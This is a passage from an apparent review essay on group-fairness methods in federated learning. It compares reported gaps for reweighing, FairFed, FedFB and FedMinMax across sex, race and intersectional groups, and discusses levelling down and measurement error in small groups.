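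The close agreement after reweighing may be partly coincidence, particularly if Chang and Shokri's 0.045 is mostly measurement error. Still, it suggests that the results differ mainly in how unfair FedAvg was before reweighing. Percentage improvements are of little use for judging a method unless the starting gaps are similar.

The papers make it possible to check some explanations for the different starting points.

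Both studies define the equalized odds gap by the same formula, but Chang and Shokri average the local gaps, while Yu and colleagues' notation suggests that they measure one global gap. This could matter if the model favoured men in some states and women in others, since opposite gaps would cancel in the pooled records. But that is unlikely for income, and the studies agree closely on the other two tasks, so the way the gap is measured probably doesn't explain a threefold difference.

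The difference in training may be much larger than 200 rounds against 100. Chang and Shokri's parties go through all of their records in every round, taking about 31 steps per round and over 6,000 in total. Yu and colleagues describe each party calculating one gradient on one batch per round, or 100 steps in total. If they trained exactly as described, their income model may not have had time to learn to rely on sex as strongly as Chang and Shokri's did. Its lower accuracy is consistent with this. However, the accuracies on the other two tasks match Chang and Shokri's almost exactly, which would be surprising after so little training.

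Chang and Shokri's encoding gives 54 input features for income, 109 for employment and 154 for health insurance. Yu and colleagues report the same storage requirement for the saved models in all their census tasks, although more inputs would normally mean more parameters. They may have encoded the data differently or calculated the storage only once.

Yu and colleagues don't state how many records each party has. If the parties kept their states' natural numbers of records, the largest states would dominate the average, unlike in Chang and Shokri's test. The source of the data is also uncertain in both papers. Chang and Shokri's paper is inconsistent about it, as mentioned earlier, and Yu and colleagues cite a paper about photographs of faces for their census data.

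The amount of training is the most promising explanation because it would affect both the gap and the accuracy. Chang and Shokri published their code, so someone could test this by stopping their income model after 100 single steps. Until then, their result is the better evidence of what reweighing can do when FedAvg has a large gap, though Yu and colleagues' result shows that FedAvg may not have one.

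### FairFed against FedFB

The FairFed and FedFB papers each report that their own method is the fairer of the two. Both papers compare the methods on the Adult dataset at the same five levels of unevenness. These are the demographic parity gaps, with accuracy in brackets.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 10 | α = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFed paper: FairFed with reweighing | 0.116 (83.0%) | 0.119 (83.4%) | 0.111 (83.2%) | 0.107 (82.9%) | 0.108 (82.9%) |
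| FairFed paper: FedFB | 0.093 (82.5%) | 0.100 (82.5%) | 0.103 (82.9%) | 0.157 (83.2%) | 0.156 (83.2%) |
| FedFB paper: FairFed | 0.021 (77.5%) | 0.037 (79.4%) | 0.061 (81.9%) | 0.065 (82.4%) | 0.065 (82.4%) |
| FedFB paper: FedFB | 0.042 (79.9%) | 0.034 (76.9%) | 0.038 (77.2%) | 0.063 (82.2%) | 0.060 (76.9%) |

Differences in accuracy account for much of the disagreement. In Zeng and colleagues' own comparison, their method has a smaller gap than FairFed in four of the five splits. In three of those four, it is 2.5 to 5.5 points less accurate than FairFed and not much more accurate than a model that always predicts "no". In the fourth, the two methods are practically equal. In the most uneven split, FairFed has the smaller gap but lower accuracy.

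Ezzeldin and colleagues base their claim mainly on equal opportunity. On that measure, FairFed with reweighing was closer to zero than FedFB in the two most uneven splits, but FedFB was slightly closer in the other three. FairFed led in the more even splits only when combined with FairBatch instead of reweighing. In their table, FedFB did better on demographic parity in the three most uneven splits.

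Zeng and colleagues also copied the FedFB paper's figures for FairFed from an earlier, 2021 version of the FairFed paper instead of running FairFed themselves. In the most uneven split, the 2021 version reported a demographic parity gap of 0.021 with 77.5% accuracy, while the 2023 version reported a gap of 0.116 with 83.0% accuracy. These look like very different compromises between fairness and accuracy, and neither shows how small a gap FairFed could achieve at FedFB's level of accuracy.

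In later comparisons by other researchers, Zhang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both found a smaller demographic parity gap with FedFB than with FairFed when predicting income. They disagree about accuracy, which was higher with FedFB on Adult but with FairFed on the states. FedFB therefore has a modest advantage for demographic parity, but there is no good evidence that either method is better for equal opportunity.

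### Choosing the settings by the fairest result

Both papers also chose settings in a way that can make a method look fairer than it is. Ezzeldin and colleagues tried several settings for every method and reported the one whose average equal opportunity difference was closest to zero. They don't mention using separate records to choose it. Zeng and colleagues tried eight step sizes for FedFB's coefficients and kept the fairest, though they also describe cross-validation on the training records.

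Suppose a method has no true gap under any setting, but its measured difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. A single setting would show an average gap of 0.016. The smallest gap among three settings would average about 0.007, and among twelve about 0.002. The FairFed paper's grid has three settings for FairFed with reweighing and twelve for FedFB, so the imbalance, if anything, favours FedFB. Results for different settings on the same data are not independent, so the real effect of choosing the best setting is probably smaller than this, but it is large enough to matter when the leading methods differ by a few thousandths.

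Choosing settings by fairness alone also hides the loss of accuracy. A setting that gains 0.005 in fairness and loses five points of accuracy would be chosen. A better comparison would set a minimum accuracy for each method, choose the fairest setting that reaches it on validation records, and report the gap on test records not used in that choice. Plotting the whole tradeoff between accuracy and fairness would also work, as Zeng and colleagues do for some of their tests.

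### What artificial parties leave out

Salazar and colleagues found that 33 of 48 works on group fairness in federated learning used Adult, which they consider overused because it is old and its features are outdated. In a broader criticism from 2025, Taik and colleagues found that most of the papers they reviewed use simulated parties, and fewer than 10% test their methods on data from the field they claim to serve. For example, a paper motivated by hospitals or banks may test its method on Adult.

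Taik and colleagues accept that such tests are useful for prototypes and easy to reproduce, but object that they reduce the differences between real organisations to a statistical pattern. Among the papers on group fairness, they found only one that was both motivated by and tested on real federated data. That count seems slightly harsh, given that FairFed was tested on hospital staff, although all three parties in that test belonged to one hospital.

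There is also no standard way to divide Adult among parties. Zeng and colleagues used two parties, and Ezzeldin and colleagues used five. *Training Fair Models in Federated Learning without Data Privacy Infringement* (2021) divided 40,000 records evenly among 50 parties, so each had 800 records, including only about 30 for high-earning women. An even division like this can test whether a method works with small parties, but not whether it works when the parties differ from one another.

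How the data is divided among parties can even change which sex is in the majority. Lei and colleagues gave one party 2,000 men and 400 women, and each of four others 400 men and 2,000 women. Their federation is 70% female, while Adult as a whole is about one-third female. They call the mostly male party "underrepresented", which is correct within their federation, although women are usually the underrepresented group on this task.

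Ezzeldin and colleagues' main test on Adult has a less obvious problem. They distribute the women at random among the parties, and then the men, so only the *numbers* of women and men differ between parties. The high-earning women at any party are therefore a random sample of all high-earning women, and the same is true of the men. For any model fixed in advance, this means that

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a, Y=1, C=k) = \Pr(\hat Y=1 \mid A=a, Y=1)$$

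at every party $k$. Apart from chance, every local equal opportunity difference equals the global one.

In this test, the distance that FairFed uses to set its weights is therefore almost entirely sampling error, which is largest at parties with few high-earning women or few high-earning men. FairFed may have improved the result because it reduced the influence of parties whose reweighing depended on very few people. That would be useful, but a simple rule based on counts might do the same. The test can't show whether FairFed helps in the situation it was designed for, where some parties' data are truly more biased than others'.

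Dividing census records by state avoids this problem, because women's and men's incomes really do differ from state to state. It is still a simplification, since states are not organisations that train models together, and a bank's customers are not a random sample of a state's workers. FeDa4Fair, a library by Heilmann and colleagues, generates data sets in which parties have different biases and provides shared benchmarks for comparing methods. If Chang and Shokri had used the same records for each state as Yu and colleagues, differences in the data could not explain why the two studies' FedAvg models gave different results.

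## Which group gains and which group loses

A gap is the difference between two rates, so it can shrink because the lower rate rises or because the higher one falls. Suppose women's true positive rate changes from $w$ to $w'$ and men's from $m$ to $m'$, with men's at least as high throughout. The gap then shrinks by

$$(w' - w) + (m - m').$$

The first term is the women's gain and the second is the men's loss. If a paper reports only the gap before and after reweighting, readers can calculate the sum of the two terms but not the size of each.

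In the invented test from the first section, the model correctly identifies 10 of the 20 high-earning women and 28 of the 40 high-earning men, which gives an equal opportunity difference of −0.20. Here are two ways to reduce it to −0.05 without changing any predictions for low earners.

| | Before | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's true positive rate | 10/20 = 0.50 | 13/20 = 0.65 | 10/20 = 0.50 |
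| Men's true positive rate | 28/40 = 0.70 | 28/40 = 0.70 | 22/40 = 0.55 |
| Equal opportunity difference | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Accuracy, women | 86% | 89% | 86% |
| Accuracy, men | 79% | 79% | 73% |
| Accuracy, everyone | 82.5% | 84% | 79.5% |

In Outcome A, the model recognises three more women and nobody loses. In Outcome B, it misses six more men and no woman gains.

Overall accuracy distinguishes these two outcomes in this case, but one group's gain can also offset the other's loss. If women and men each make up half of the people, a 2-point gain in accuracy for women and a 2.8-point loss for men change overall accuracy by 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.8 = −0.4 points. Chang and Shokri measured a 0.4-point fall after reweighing, which could also result from a 0.4-point loss for both groups or from much larger changes in opposite directions.

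### How reweighing moves each group's rates

In the same invented test, reweighing gives each high-earning woman a weight of 1.50 and each other woman 0.88. High-earning men get 0.75 and other men 1.17. As noted earlier, such weights act like a change of threshold if the model's estimated probabilities are right. With weights $r_1$ for a group's high earners and $r_0$ for its other members, the threshold moves from 0.5 to

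$$\frac{r_0}{r_0 + r_1},$$

which is 0.37 for women and 0.61 for men. Women with an estimated chance between 37% and 50% now get a "yes", and men with a chance between 50% and 61% no longer do.

Suppose there are five such women, two of them high earners, and seven such men, four of them high earners.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners predicted "yes" | 10 | 12 | 28 | 24 |
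| Low earners predicted "yes" | 4 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| True positive rate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 71% | 63% | 76% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 85% | 79% | 78% |

Precision is the share of people predicted "yes" who are high earners. It falls for women because the model adds "yes" predictions it is least certain about, and rises for men because the model drops such predictions. Women's true positive rate therefore rises while their precision falls, and the reverse happens for men, so "better performance for women" means little unless the measure is specified.

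Accuracy falls slightly for both groups. A new "yes" is probably wrong when the person's chance of a high income is below 50%, and a withdrawn "yes" was probably right when the chance is above 50%. But the original model may have underestimated women's chances, for instance because it mainly learned patterns that hold for men. If three of the five women were high earners instead of two, women's accuracy would rise to 87%. If the model had overestimated men's chances and only three of the seven men were high earners, men's accuracy would rise to 80%. Accuracy can therefore go up or down in either group, depending on the original model's errors near the threshold.

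The same change in true positive rate affects more people in a group with more positive cases. In the example, the rate rises by 0.10 for women and falls by 0.10 for men, so the model recognises two more women and four fewer men. The difference is larger on Adult, which has roughly 1,800 high-earning women and 9,800 high-earning men. If the rate rose by 5 points for women and fell by 5 points for men there, the model would recognise about 90 more women and about 490 fewer men.

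### What the federated income test shows

Chang and Shokri plotted results for women and men separately, before and after reweighing on the Income-Sex task. Women's results improved and men's got worse, which they describe as a gain for the minority group at the majority's expense. The demographic parity gap fell by about 14 points with local reweighing, but they show the results for each sex only as curves, without figures, so we can't tell how much of this fall came from women's gains.

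Their ROC curves for the models without reweighing, which plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, were nearly the same for women and men. The models were therefore about equally good at ranking high earners above low earners within each sex. The equalized odds gap was large because a single threshold put women and men at different points on these similar curves. In that case, a method can close most of the gap by moving women up their curve and men down theirs, as in the example.

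The other plot shows precision against the true positive rate, also called recall. Precision was noticeably higher for men, especially at the most biased party. Chang and Shokri conclude that ROC curves are usually misleading when the data are imbalanced. But when more men than women are high earners, equal ROC curves should produce a difference in precision. If the true positive rate is 0.60 and the false positive rate 0.10 for both sexes in the invented test, the model is right about 12 of the 20 women it predicts "yes" for (60%) and 24 of the 30 men (80%). The precision plot therefore shows that a "yes" is less reliable for a woman, which matters to a lender, but not that the model is worse at telling high-earning women from other women.

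### Results by group in centralized training

The most detailed figures for each group come from centralized training. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight methods, including reweighing, on five data sets. It combined eight choices of data set and sensitive attribute with four types of model, giving 32 tasks, and ran each method 20 times per task. In four of the tasks, the models predict income on the Adult data set, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The averages below are for reweighing over all 32 tasks.

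| | Advantaged group: before | After | Disadvantaged group: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with the favourable prediction | 0.489 | 0.446 | 0.348 | 0.385 |
| True positive rate | 0.704 | 0.646 | 0.605 | 0.661 |
| False positive rate | 0.334 | 0.291 | 0.229 | 0.267 |

All three rates moved as in the invented example. The fall in the advantaged group's true positive rate and the rise in the disadvantaged group's contributed almost equally to closing the gap, and the disadvantaged group's rate ended slightly higher on average. Reweighing significantly lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate in 20 of the 32 tasks and raised it in none, while it significantly raised the disadvantaged group's in 18 and lowered it in none. Some changes were large, such as the fall in the advantaged group's rate from 0.539 to 0.350 in one task.

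Chen and colleagues call this pattern zero-sum. One group does gain while the other loses, but they did not show that the gains and losses balance, and the groups differ in size. They also report that larger improvements in fairness came with larger losses for the advantaged group. That correlation is partly arithmetic, because the fairness gap is the difference between the two groups' rates.

Earlier studies of images and text had found worse results, in which fairness methods harmed the advantaged group, or every group, without helping the disadvantaged one. Chen and colleagues suggest this happened because the large image networks had memorized their training data. Their own models had an average training error of 9%, and each group's results changed in the same direction on training and test records. If they are right, their results are a reasonable guide for federations that train small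 models on tabular data, but a poor one for hospitals that train large image networks.

### Who gained under FedMinMax

Papadaki and colleagues report federated results by group, but as losses rather than error rates. They divided the Adult dataset among 40 parties, each with the same mix of people, and treated the four combinations of sex and income as groups. A loss of $L$ corresponds to a probability of $e^{-L}$ for the correct answer, so the last two columns below give the losses as typical probabilities.

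| | FedAvg: loss | FedMinMax: loss | FedAvg: probability | FedMinMax: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-earning women | 1.121 | 0.347 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| High-earning men | 0.697 | 0.453 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Low-earning men | 0.255 | 0.414 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Low-earning women | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.92 | 0.66 |

High earners of both sexes did better under FedMinMax than under FedAvg, women by far the most, and low earners of both sexes did worse. Low-earning women had the lowest loss of any group under FedAvg, and FedMinMax made it five times as large. Because about 89% of the women in Adult are low earners, the average loss for all women roughly doubled, from about 0.20 to 0.41, while the average for all men rose only from about 0.39 to 0.43. Someone who compared only the averages by sex would conclude that FedMinMax had mainly hurt women.

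Whether a group gains or loses depends on how people use the prediction. For a low-earning woman, a higher loss means that the model rates her as more likely to have a high income. She benefits from this mistake if it helps her get a loan that she can repay, but not if she can't repay it.

The final group weights that Papadaki and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with these losses. Low-earning men have a weight of 0.697, high-earning men 0.301, and each group of women 0.001. Women would have almost no influence on a model trained with these weights, yet high-earning women ended up with the lowest loss. FedMinMax outputs the average of the models from all rounds, so different weights earlier in training may explain the result, but the table lists only the final weights.

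### The levelling-down objection

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods close gaps by making the better-served group worse off. They object only to losses that are "not causally linked to improvements in performance for disadvantaged groups" and therefore only equalize the groups' results.

They give several reasons to reject such losses. In medicine, for instance, a correct diagnosis is valuable in itself, so missing more cancers in one group harms those patients and helps nobody. They also argue that levelling down shows a lack of equal concern for the people affected, may stigmatise them and weakens solidarity. It also fails to solve the disadvantaged group's problem, although helping that group was presumably the point. Finally, it conflicts with many theories of justice, including those based on giving priority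 to the worst off and those based on everyone having enough.

Some papers define levelling down more narrowly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term only when a fairness requirement harms some group and benefits none. Outcome B at the start of this section fits this definition, but reweighing on the Income-Sex task does not, because women gained. Reweighing might still count as levelling down under Mittelstadt and colleagues' condition, since women could have gained just as much with a smaller loss for men.

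In the reweighing example, five more women and seven fewer men get a "yes", so the total falls from 51 to 49. If a bank can make only 51 loans, five of the men must lose theirs so that the five women can get loans, but the other two lose theirs without anyone else getting one. Without that limit, the bank could approve the five women and still approve all seven men.

The training method can also link the two groups. A model that doesn't use sex as an input can't easily raise its predictions for women without also changing them for men with similar jobs and education. Chang and Shokri's models did use sex, so they could have treated the groups more independently. For example, one could leave men's weights at 1 and give each high-earning woman a weight of 2 and each other woman 0.75. In the invented data, high earners would then make up 40% of the women's total weight, the same as for men.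 Women would get more false positives than with ordinary reweighing, because their threshold would fall to 0.27. Chang and Shokri did not test weights like these, so how much of the men's loss was necessary is unclear.

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in centralized training with MirrorFair, a method that trains one model on the original records and another on altered copies, then combines their predictions. They compared applying it to everyone with applying it only to the disadvantaged group and keeping the original predictions for the advantaged one. The disadvantaged group's true positive rate did not differ significantly between the two approaches in 31 of the 32 tasks. When the advantaged group kept its original predictions, its true positive rate was higher in 16 tasks and lower in one. Accuracy was about the same. The overall share of favourable predictions rose by 3.3 points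 when MirrorFair was applied only to the disadvantaged group, compared with 2.3 when it was applied to everyone.

Much of the advantaged group's loss under MirrorFair was therefore avoidable wherever decision-makers can accept an extra point of favourable predictions. Avoiding that loss made the demographic parity gap significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in one. It also requires decision-makers to treat people differently by group. Reweighing may behave differently from MirrorFair, but these results are the best available evidence that women's gains do not always depend on men's losses.

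In a federation, the people who lose may also be at a different party from the one with the original problem. In the earlier example, men at Party A had an advantage, so global weights counted against men at Party B, even though the labels there had no gap between groups. The men at Party B can fairly ask whether their loss helps anyone there.

### When a method makes everyone worse off

There are clear cases of levelling down. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) adjusted thresholds to satisfy equalized odds and found that accuracy fell by 13.3 points both overall and for the worst-served group, and by a similar amount for every other group. The audit would still have recorded a real improvement in fairness.

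The difference between the groups' ROC curves explains this. If the model ranks people better in one group than in another, equalized odds makes that group's results worse, because the other group cannot reach its rates. This should be a smaller problem for Chang and Shokri's income models, since their ROC curves for women and men were similar. A party could plot these curves before it chooses a method. If they are far apart, equalized odds will probably require levelling down, and better data on the worse-served group may help more than new weights.

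Advertising provides examples outside prediction tasks of this kind. In simulations with strong competition between advertisers, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* found that the cheapest way for a platform to show important advertisements equally to men and women was to show fewer to men and no more to women. Requiring the platform to keep the total number constant prevented this. In a study of real advertisements, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that Meta's system improved its official fairness measure but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements.

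### Biased labels and minimum standards

A defender of reweighing can reply that men's earlier advantage may not have been deserved. If loan officers were too generous to men, the data record some men as good borrowers who are not, and men's measured true positive rate falls partly because unjustified approvals are removed. If four of the 40 "qualified" men in the example were wrongly labelled, and those same four lose their approval, then no man who is actually qualified loses his.

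This reply needs evidence from outside the data set, such as later repayments, because nobody can tell from the labels alone which of them are wrong. It is also weaker for income prediction than for loan decisions, because a high-earning man whom the model now misses really did have a high income. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down could sometimes be justified, but argue that researchers on fair machine learning rarely measure or report what would be needed to justify it.

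Their alternative is a minimum rate that every group must reach. With a minimum true positive rate of 0.60, the model in the example would have to identify two more high-earning women, while men could stay at 0.70, leaving a gap of 0.10. Whoever sets the minimum has to decide what rate is acceptable, which a target of zero difference doesn't require.

Minimax methods such as FedMinMax improve the worst group's result as far as possible. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) supports this approach with a theorem about a decision-maker who accepts people above a threshold. Giving fairness more importance never lowers any group's acceptance rate if fairness means improving the worst-off group's position, but it can lower the advantaged group's rate if fairness means equality. However, the theorem is about acceptance rates, while FedMinMax minimises losses, and other groups' losses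 can rise as the worst group's loss falls.

Papadaki and colleagues argue that FedMinMax harms other groups only when necessary, but one of their own tests raises doubts about this. They trained a network to recognise ten types of clothing, treated each type as a group, and divided the photographs evenly among 40 parties. These are the losses, here a kind of squared error, for three of the types.

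| | FedAvg | Agnostic federated learning | FedMinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirts | 0.492 | 0.494 | 0.307 |
| Trousers | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.191 |
| Sandals | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.207 |

FedMinMax greatly improved the results for shirts, the worst-performing group, but the losses for trousers and sandals more than tripled. Shirts are easy to confuse with T-shirts and coats, so somewhat worse results for those two groups would be understandable, but it is less clear why the network should get worse at recognising sandals. In the 2021 version of their study, Papadaki and colleagues discuss only the three types with the highest losses and leave the others to an appendix.

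The training schedule is unlikely to be the cause. Agnostic federated learning also took one step on all the data per round, and its losses were almost the same as FedAvg's. Its weights on the ten types stayed close to 0.1 each, whereas FedMinMax ended with a weight of only 0.001 on trousers and on sandals, so their losses had little effect on training. Some of the harm may still have been unavoidable, because a small network may be unable to fit every type well. Repeating the test with a higher minimum weight would help to show how much. If shirts kept most of their improvement while sandals recovered, much of the loss was avoidable.

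## Race, several attributes and parties with different aims

Most of the results so far compare women with men. Disparities between racial groups are harder to correct, partly because most racial classifications have several groups, some of them very small.

### Income gaps between racial groups

Chang and Shokri repeated their reweighing test with nine racial groups on the 51 equal-sized census parties. Yu and colleagues also tested income and race, but do not state how many groups they used.

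| Study | Method | Equalized odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Shokri | FedAvg | 0.514 | 0.322 |
| | Local reweighing | 0.367 | 0.222 |
| | Global reweighing | 0.353 | 0.212 |
| Yu and colleagues | FedAvg | 0.340 | 0.208 |
| | Local reweighing | 0.366 | 0.223 |
| | FairFed | 0.332 | 0.218 |
| | FedFB | 0.332 | 0.197 |
| | Random noise | 0.320 | 0.309 |
| | EquFL | 0.298 | 0.186 |

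In Chang and Shokri's test, global reweighing narrowed the equalized odds gap by 31% and local reweighing by 29%, while accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 78.3%. This is a clear improvement, but a smaller one than from reweighing by sex, which narrowed the gap between women and men by more than three-quarters. In Yu and colleagues' test, local reweighing widened both racial gaps and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

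The two studies report almost the same gaps after local reweighing: 0.367 and 0.366 for equalized odds, and 0.222 and 0.223 for demographic parity. As with sex, they report different gaps for FedAvg before reweighing.

If Yu and colleagues' runs varied about as much as Chang and Shokri's (a standard deviation of roughly 0.02), the rise of 0.026 after reweighing is about two standard errors, and the improvements from FairFed and FedFB are each less than one standard error. Random noise narrowed the equalized odds gap more than FairFed or FedFB did. Only EquFL's 12% reduction is clearly larger than chance would explain.

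Ezzeldin and colleagues kept the states' natural sizes and divided people into white and non-white. Wyoming has 3,064 records and California 195,665, and the white share ranges from 26% in Hawaii to 96% in Vermont. The equal opportunity difference was −0.062 with FedAvg, −0.066 with local reweighing and −0.050 with FairFed. Accuracy was about 80% in all three cases. Local reweighing evidently didn't help, though a change of 0.004 is too small to show that it did harm. Ezzeldin and colleagues attribute its failure to the differences between states.

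Dividing people into only white and non-white may be part of the problem. A hypothetical party has 600 white, 200 Asian and 200 Black people, of whom 240, 110 and 50 are high earners. High earners make up 40% of both the white and non-white groups, so every weight is 1 and reweighing changes nothing. But 55% of the Asian group and only 25% of the Black group are high earners. With three separate groups, each high-earning Black person would get a weight of 1.6. The non-white populations of Hawaii and Vermont are also very different, so a correction that suits one state may not suit the other.

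This simplification is common. Wang and colleagues also grouped race into white and non-white on the Adult dataset. Salazar and colleagues found that only nine of 48 works on group fairness in federated learning considered an attribute with more than two values.

Reweighing can also fail when there are only two groups and neither is small. Ezzeldin and colleagues tested the methods on COMPAS, a data set on reoffending, with race recorded as white or non-white. When they divided the records evenly, FedAvg's equal opportunity difference was −0.078 and global reweighing left it at −0.077. FairFed reached −0.061 with local reweighing and −0.031 with FairBatch. On Adult, global reweighing had removed almost all of the gap between women and men. Ezzeldin and colleagues don't explain the contrast. It may arise because the COMPAS model relies mainly on features such as the number of earlier offences,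 which may be correlated with race and remain useful after reweighing.

### Weights and measurements in very small groups

Nine racial groups and two labels make 18 combinations, so a party with 1,000 records has about 56 records per combination on average. The actual counts are very uneven. In Vermont, for example, only about 40 of the 1,000 people would belong to the eight groups other than white.

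When a group is small, one person's income can greatly change the weights that reweighing assigns. For example, suppose 370 of a party's 1,000 records are from high earners. If ten of the 1,000 people are American Indian, the expected number of high earners among them is 10 × 0.37 = 3.7. If the group has one high earner, that person gets a weight of 3.7. If it has two, each gets 1.85. If it has none, there is no record to give extra weight to, and the ten low earners each get a weight of 0.63. The group's total weight then falls from 10 to 6.3, and it still has no high earners.

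If a group of $n_s$ people has only one high earner, that person gets a weight of $n_s P(y)$, where $P(y)$ is the overall share of high earners. The weight is 1.1 in a group of three and 11.1 in a group of 30. Even a weight of 11.1 is about 1% of this party's total weight, so it won't dominate the model. But everything the model learns locally about high earners in this group comes from one person, whose job or age may be unusual.

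This can happen with two groups as well. *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework*, by Zhou and Goel, gives an example in which a very uneven division of COMPAS among four parties left these numbers of people:

| | White, reoffended | Black, reoffended | White, did not | Black, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party 1 | 115 | 44 | 663 | 0 |
| Party 2 | 233 | 86 | 1,341 | 1 |
| Party 3 | 7 | 582 | 1 | 691 |
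| Party 4 | 2 | 693 | 1 | 818 |

At Party 3, the one white person who did not reoffend would get a local weight of 4.3. At Party 1, every Black person in the data reoffended, which no weights can change. Zhou and Goel could not measure the gap at some parties, so they divided the data more evenly for their experiments.

Global weights should be more stable than local ones because they pool the parties' counts. If each of 51 parties has ten people from a group and 51 of these 510 people are high earners, adding or removing one high earner changes the high earners' weight by only about 2%. Global reweighing produced slightly smaller racial gaps than local reweighing in Chang and Shokri's test, but both differences are a little under two standard errors. Pooling helps much less when nearly everyone in a group lives in one state.

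Small groups distort the measurement too. The equalized odds gap compares the highest and lowest rates among all groups, and the most extreme rates tend to come from the groups with the fewest people. Suppose a model correctly identifies 70% of high earners in every racial group. A party tests it on several hundred white high earners and on four smaller groups with ten high earners each. Each small group's measured rate has a standard error of

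$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.145,$$

and the difference between the highest and lowest of the five rates will average about 0.30, although the model is perfectly fair by this measure. If a group has only one high earner, its measured rate is either 0 or 1, which makes a large gap unavoidable.

The 0.353 gap that remained after global reweighing is therefore partly measurement error. It's probably not all error, because the racial gap under FedAvg was only 0.161 on the health insurance task, which had equally large test sets. Chang and Shokri do not say whether they left out groups with very few people. The fall from 0.514 is much too large to be chance, so reweighing did help, but these figures don't show how much unfairness remains. A party would learn more from a table of each group's rates and the number of people each rate is based on.

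### Does correcting for sex make race worse?

Chang and Shokri's data do not establish that reweighing by sex amplifies bias by race, as they warn it may. With local weights, the racial equalized odds gap rose from 0.514 to 0.521, but this difference of 0.007 has a standard error of about 0.016. Each method had five runs, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.021 for FedAvg and 0.030 after reweighing. With global weights, the equalized odds gap was 0.516, and the racial demographic parity gap fell slightly, from 0.322 to 0.318.

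The same table supports the more modest conclusion that correcting for one attribute leaves the gap for the other almost unchanged. Reweighing by sex removed most of the gap between women and men but had no measurable effect on the gap between racial groups. Reweighing by race left the equalized odds gap between women and men at 0.196 with local weights and 0.204 with global ones, compared with 0.198 with FedAvg.

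This may be because weights based on sex can average out within each racial group. In the invented income test, reweighing by sex gives each high-earning woman a weight of 1.50 and each high-earning man 0.75, and a third of the high earners are women. If women also make up a third of the high earners in each racial group, the average weight of high earners is 1/3 × 1.50 + 2/3 × 0.75 = 1 in every group. Low earners' weights also average 1 in every group if their mix of women and men is the same in each. Reweighing by sex then leaves the difference in labels between racial groups unchanged. If half of the Black high earners were women, their average weight would be 1.125, and reweighing by sex would slightly help to correct for race. A different mix could slightly widen the racial difference, so a party that corrects for one attribute should still measure the others.

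### Black women and other combined groups

Correcting for sex and race separately can still leave a combined group behind. Here is an invented party in which both attributes look balanced.

| | People | High earners | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 150 | 37.5% |
| White women | 400 | 170 | 42.5% |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |

High earners make up 40% of the women, and the same share of the men, the white people and the Black people. Reweighing by sex or race alone therefore gives everyone a weight of 1, even though Black women are far less likely to be high earners than anyone else. Treating the four combinations of sex and race as separate groups would give each high-earning Black woman a weight of 1.33.

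The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" to describe how such combinations can produce their own forms of discrimination. In a search that ended in March 2025, Salazar and colleagues found three works on federated learning that handled several attributes and none that addressed combined groups. Chang and Shokri did not test combined groups either, but suspect that bias against them may spread even more strongly.

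Reweighing can use the same formula for combined groups, but it needs many more people. Nine racial groups, two sexes and two labels make 36 combinations, so a party with 1,000 records would have an average of 28 in each. Adding three age bands would cut the average to nine. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) rejects the approach because the number of combinations grows exponentially while the number of people in each one shrinks.

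Some measures are designed for small groups. One adds prior information, which is roughly like adding a few imaginary people with typical results to each group. If a group has one high earner and the model misses that person, the measured true positive rate is 0. Adding ten imaginary high earners, seven of whom the model identifies, raises it to 7/11, or 0.64. Another measure, statistical parity subgroup fairness, multiplies each group's difference from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Both methods reduce the effect of chance, but they can also hide real unfairness. If predictions matched the labels in the example, the rate for Black women would be 10 percentage points below the overall rate, but the second measure would count this as only 0.01 because Black women are a tenth of the population.

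In a federation, the parties can add up their counts, but any noise they use to protect privacy affects the smallest groups most. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) limits the error in the demographic parity gap for combinations of $K$ two-valued attributes to

$$\frac{K\sigma}{\min_a n_a},$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\min_a n_a$ is the number of people in the smallest combined group. With two attributes and $\sigma = 5$, the error is at most 0.01 if the smallest group has 1,000 people. If it has ten, the limit is 1, which is no guarantee at all.

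*Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance* (2025) corrects for several attributes during training. It adds a penalty that covers all of them, and each party oversamples the rarer combinations of group and label. The penalty may help where reweighing by a single attribute does nothing. Oversampling has the same weakness as a large weight, because repeating one person's record doesn't add information about anyone else.

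Salazar and colleagues mention that a model could learn about Black women partly from groups that share characteristics with them, such as Black men. A party could apply this idea to weights by moving the weight for high-earning Black women part of the way towards the weight for all high-earning Black people. The weight would then be less sensitive to a few records, but in the example it would also move closer to 1 and leave part of the gap in place.

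### Parties that want different corrections

Chang and Shokri plotted each party's standalone gap by sex against its gap by race. Many parties had a small gap on one attribute and a large one on the other, so they could reasonably want different corrections. Some of this variation is probably due to chance, since racial gaps at single parties depend on few people. But even parties with identical gaps could want different corrections if they have different legal duties or use the model for different decisions.

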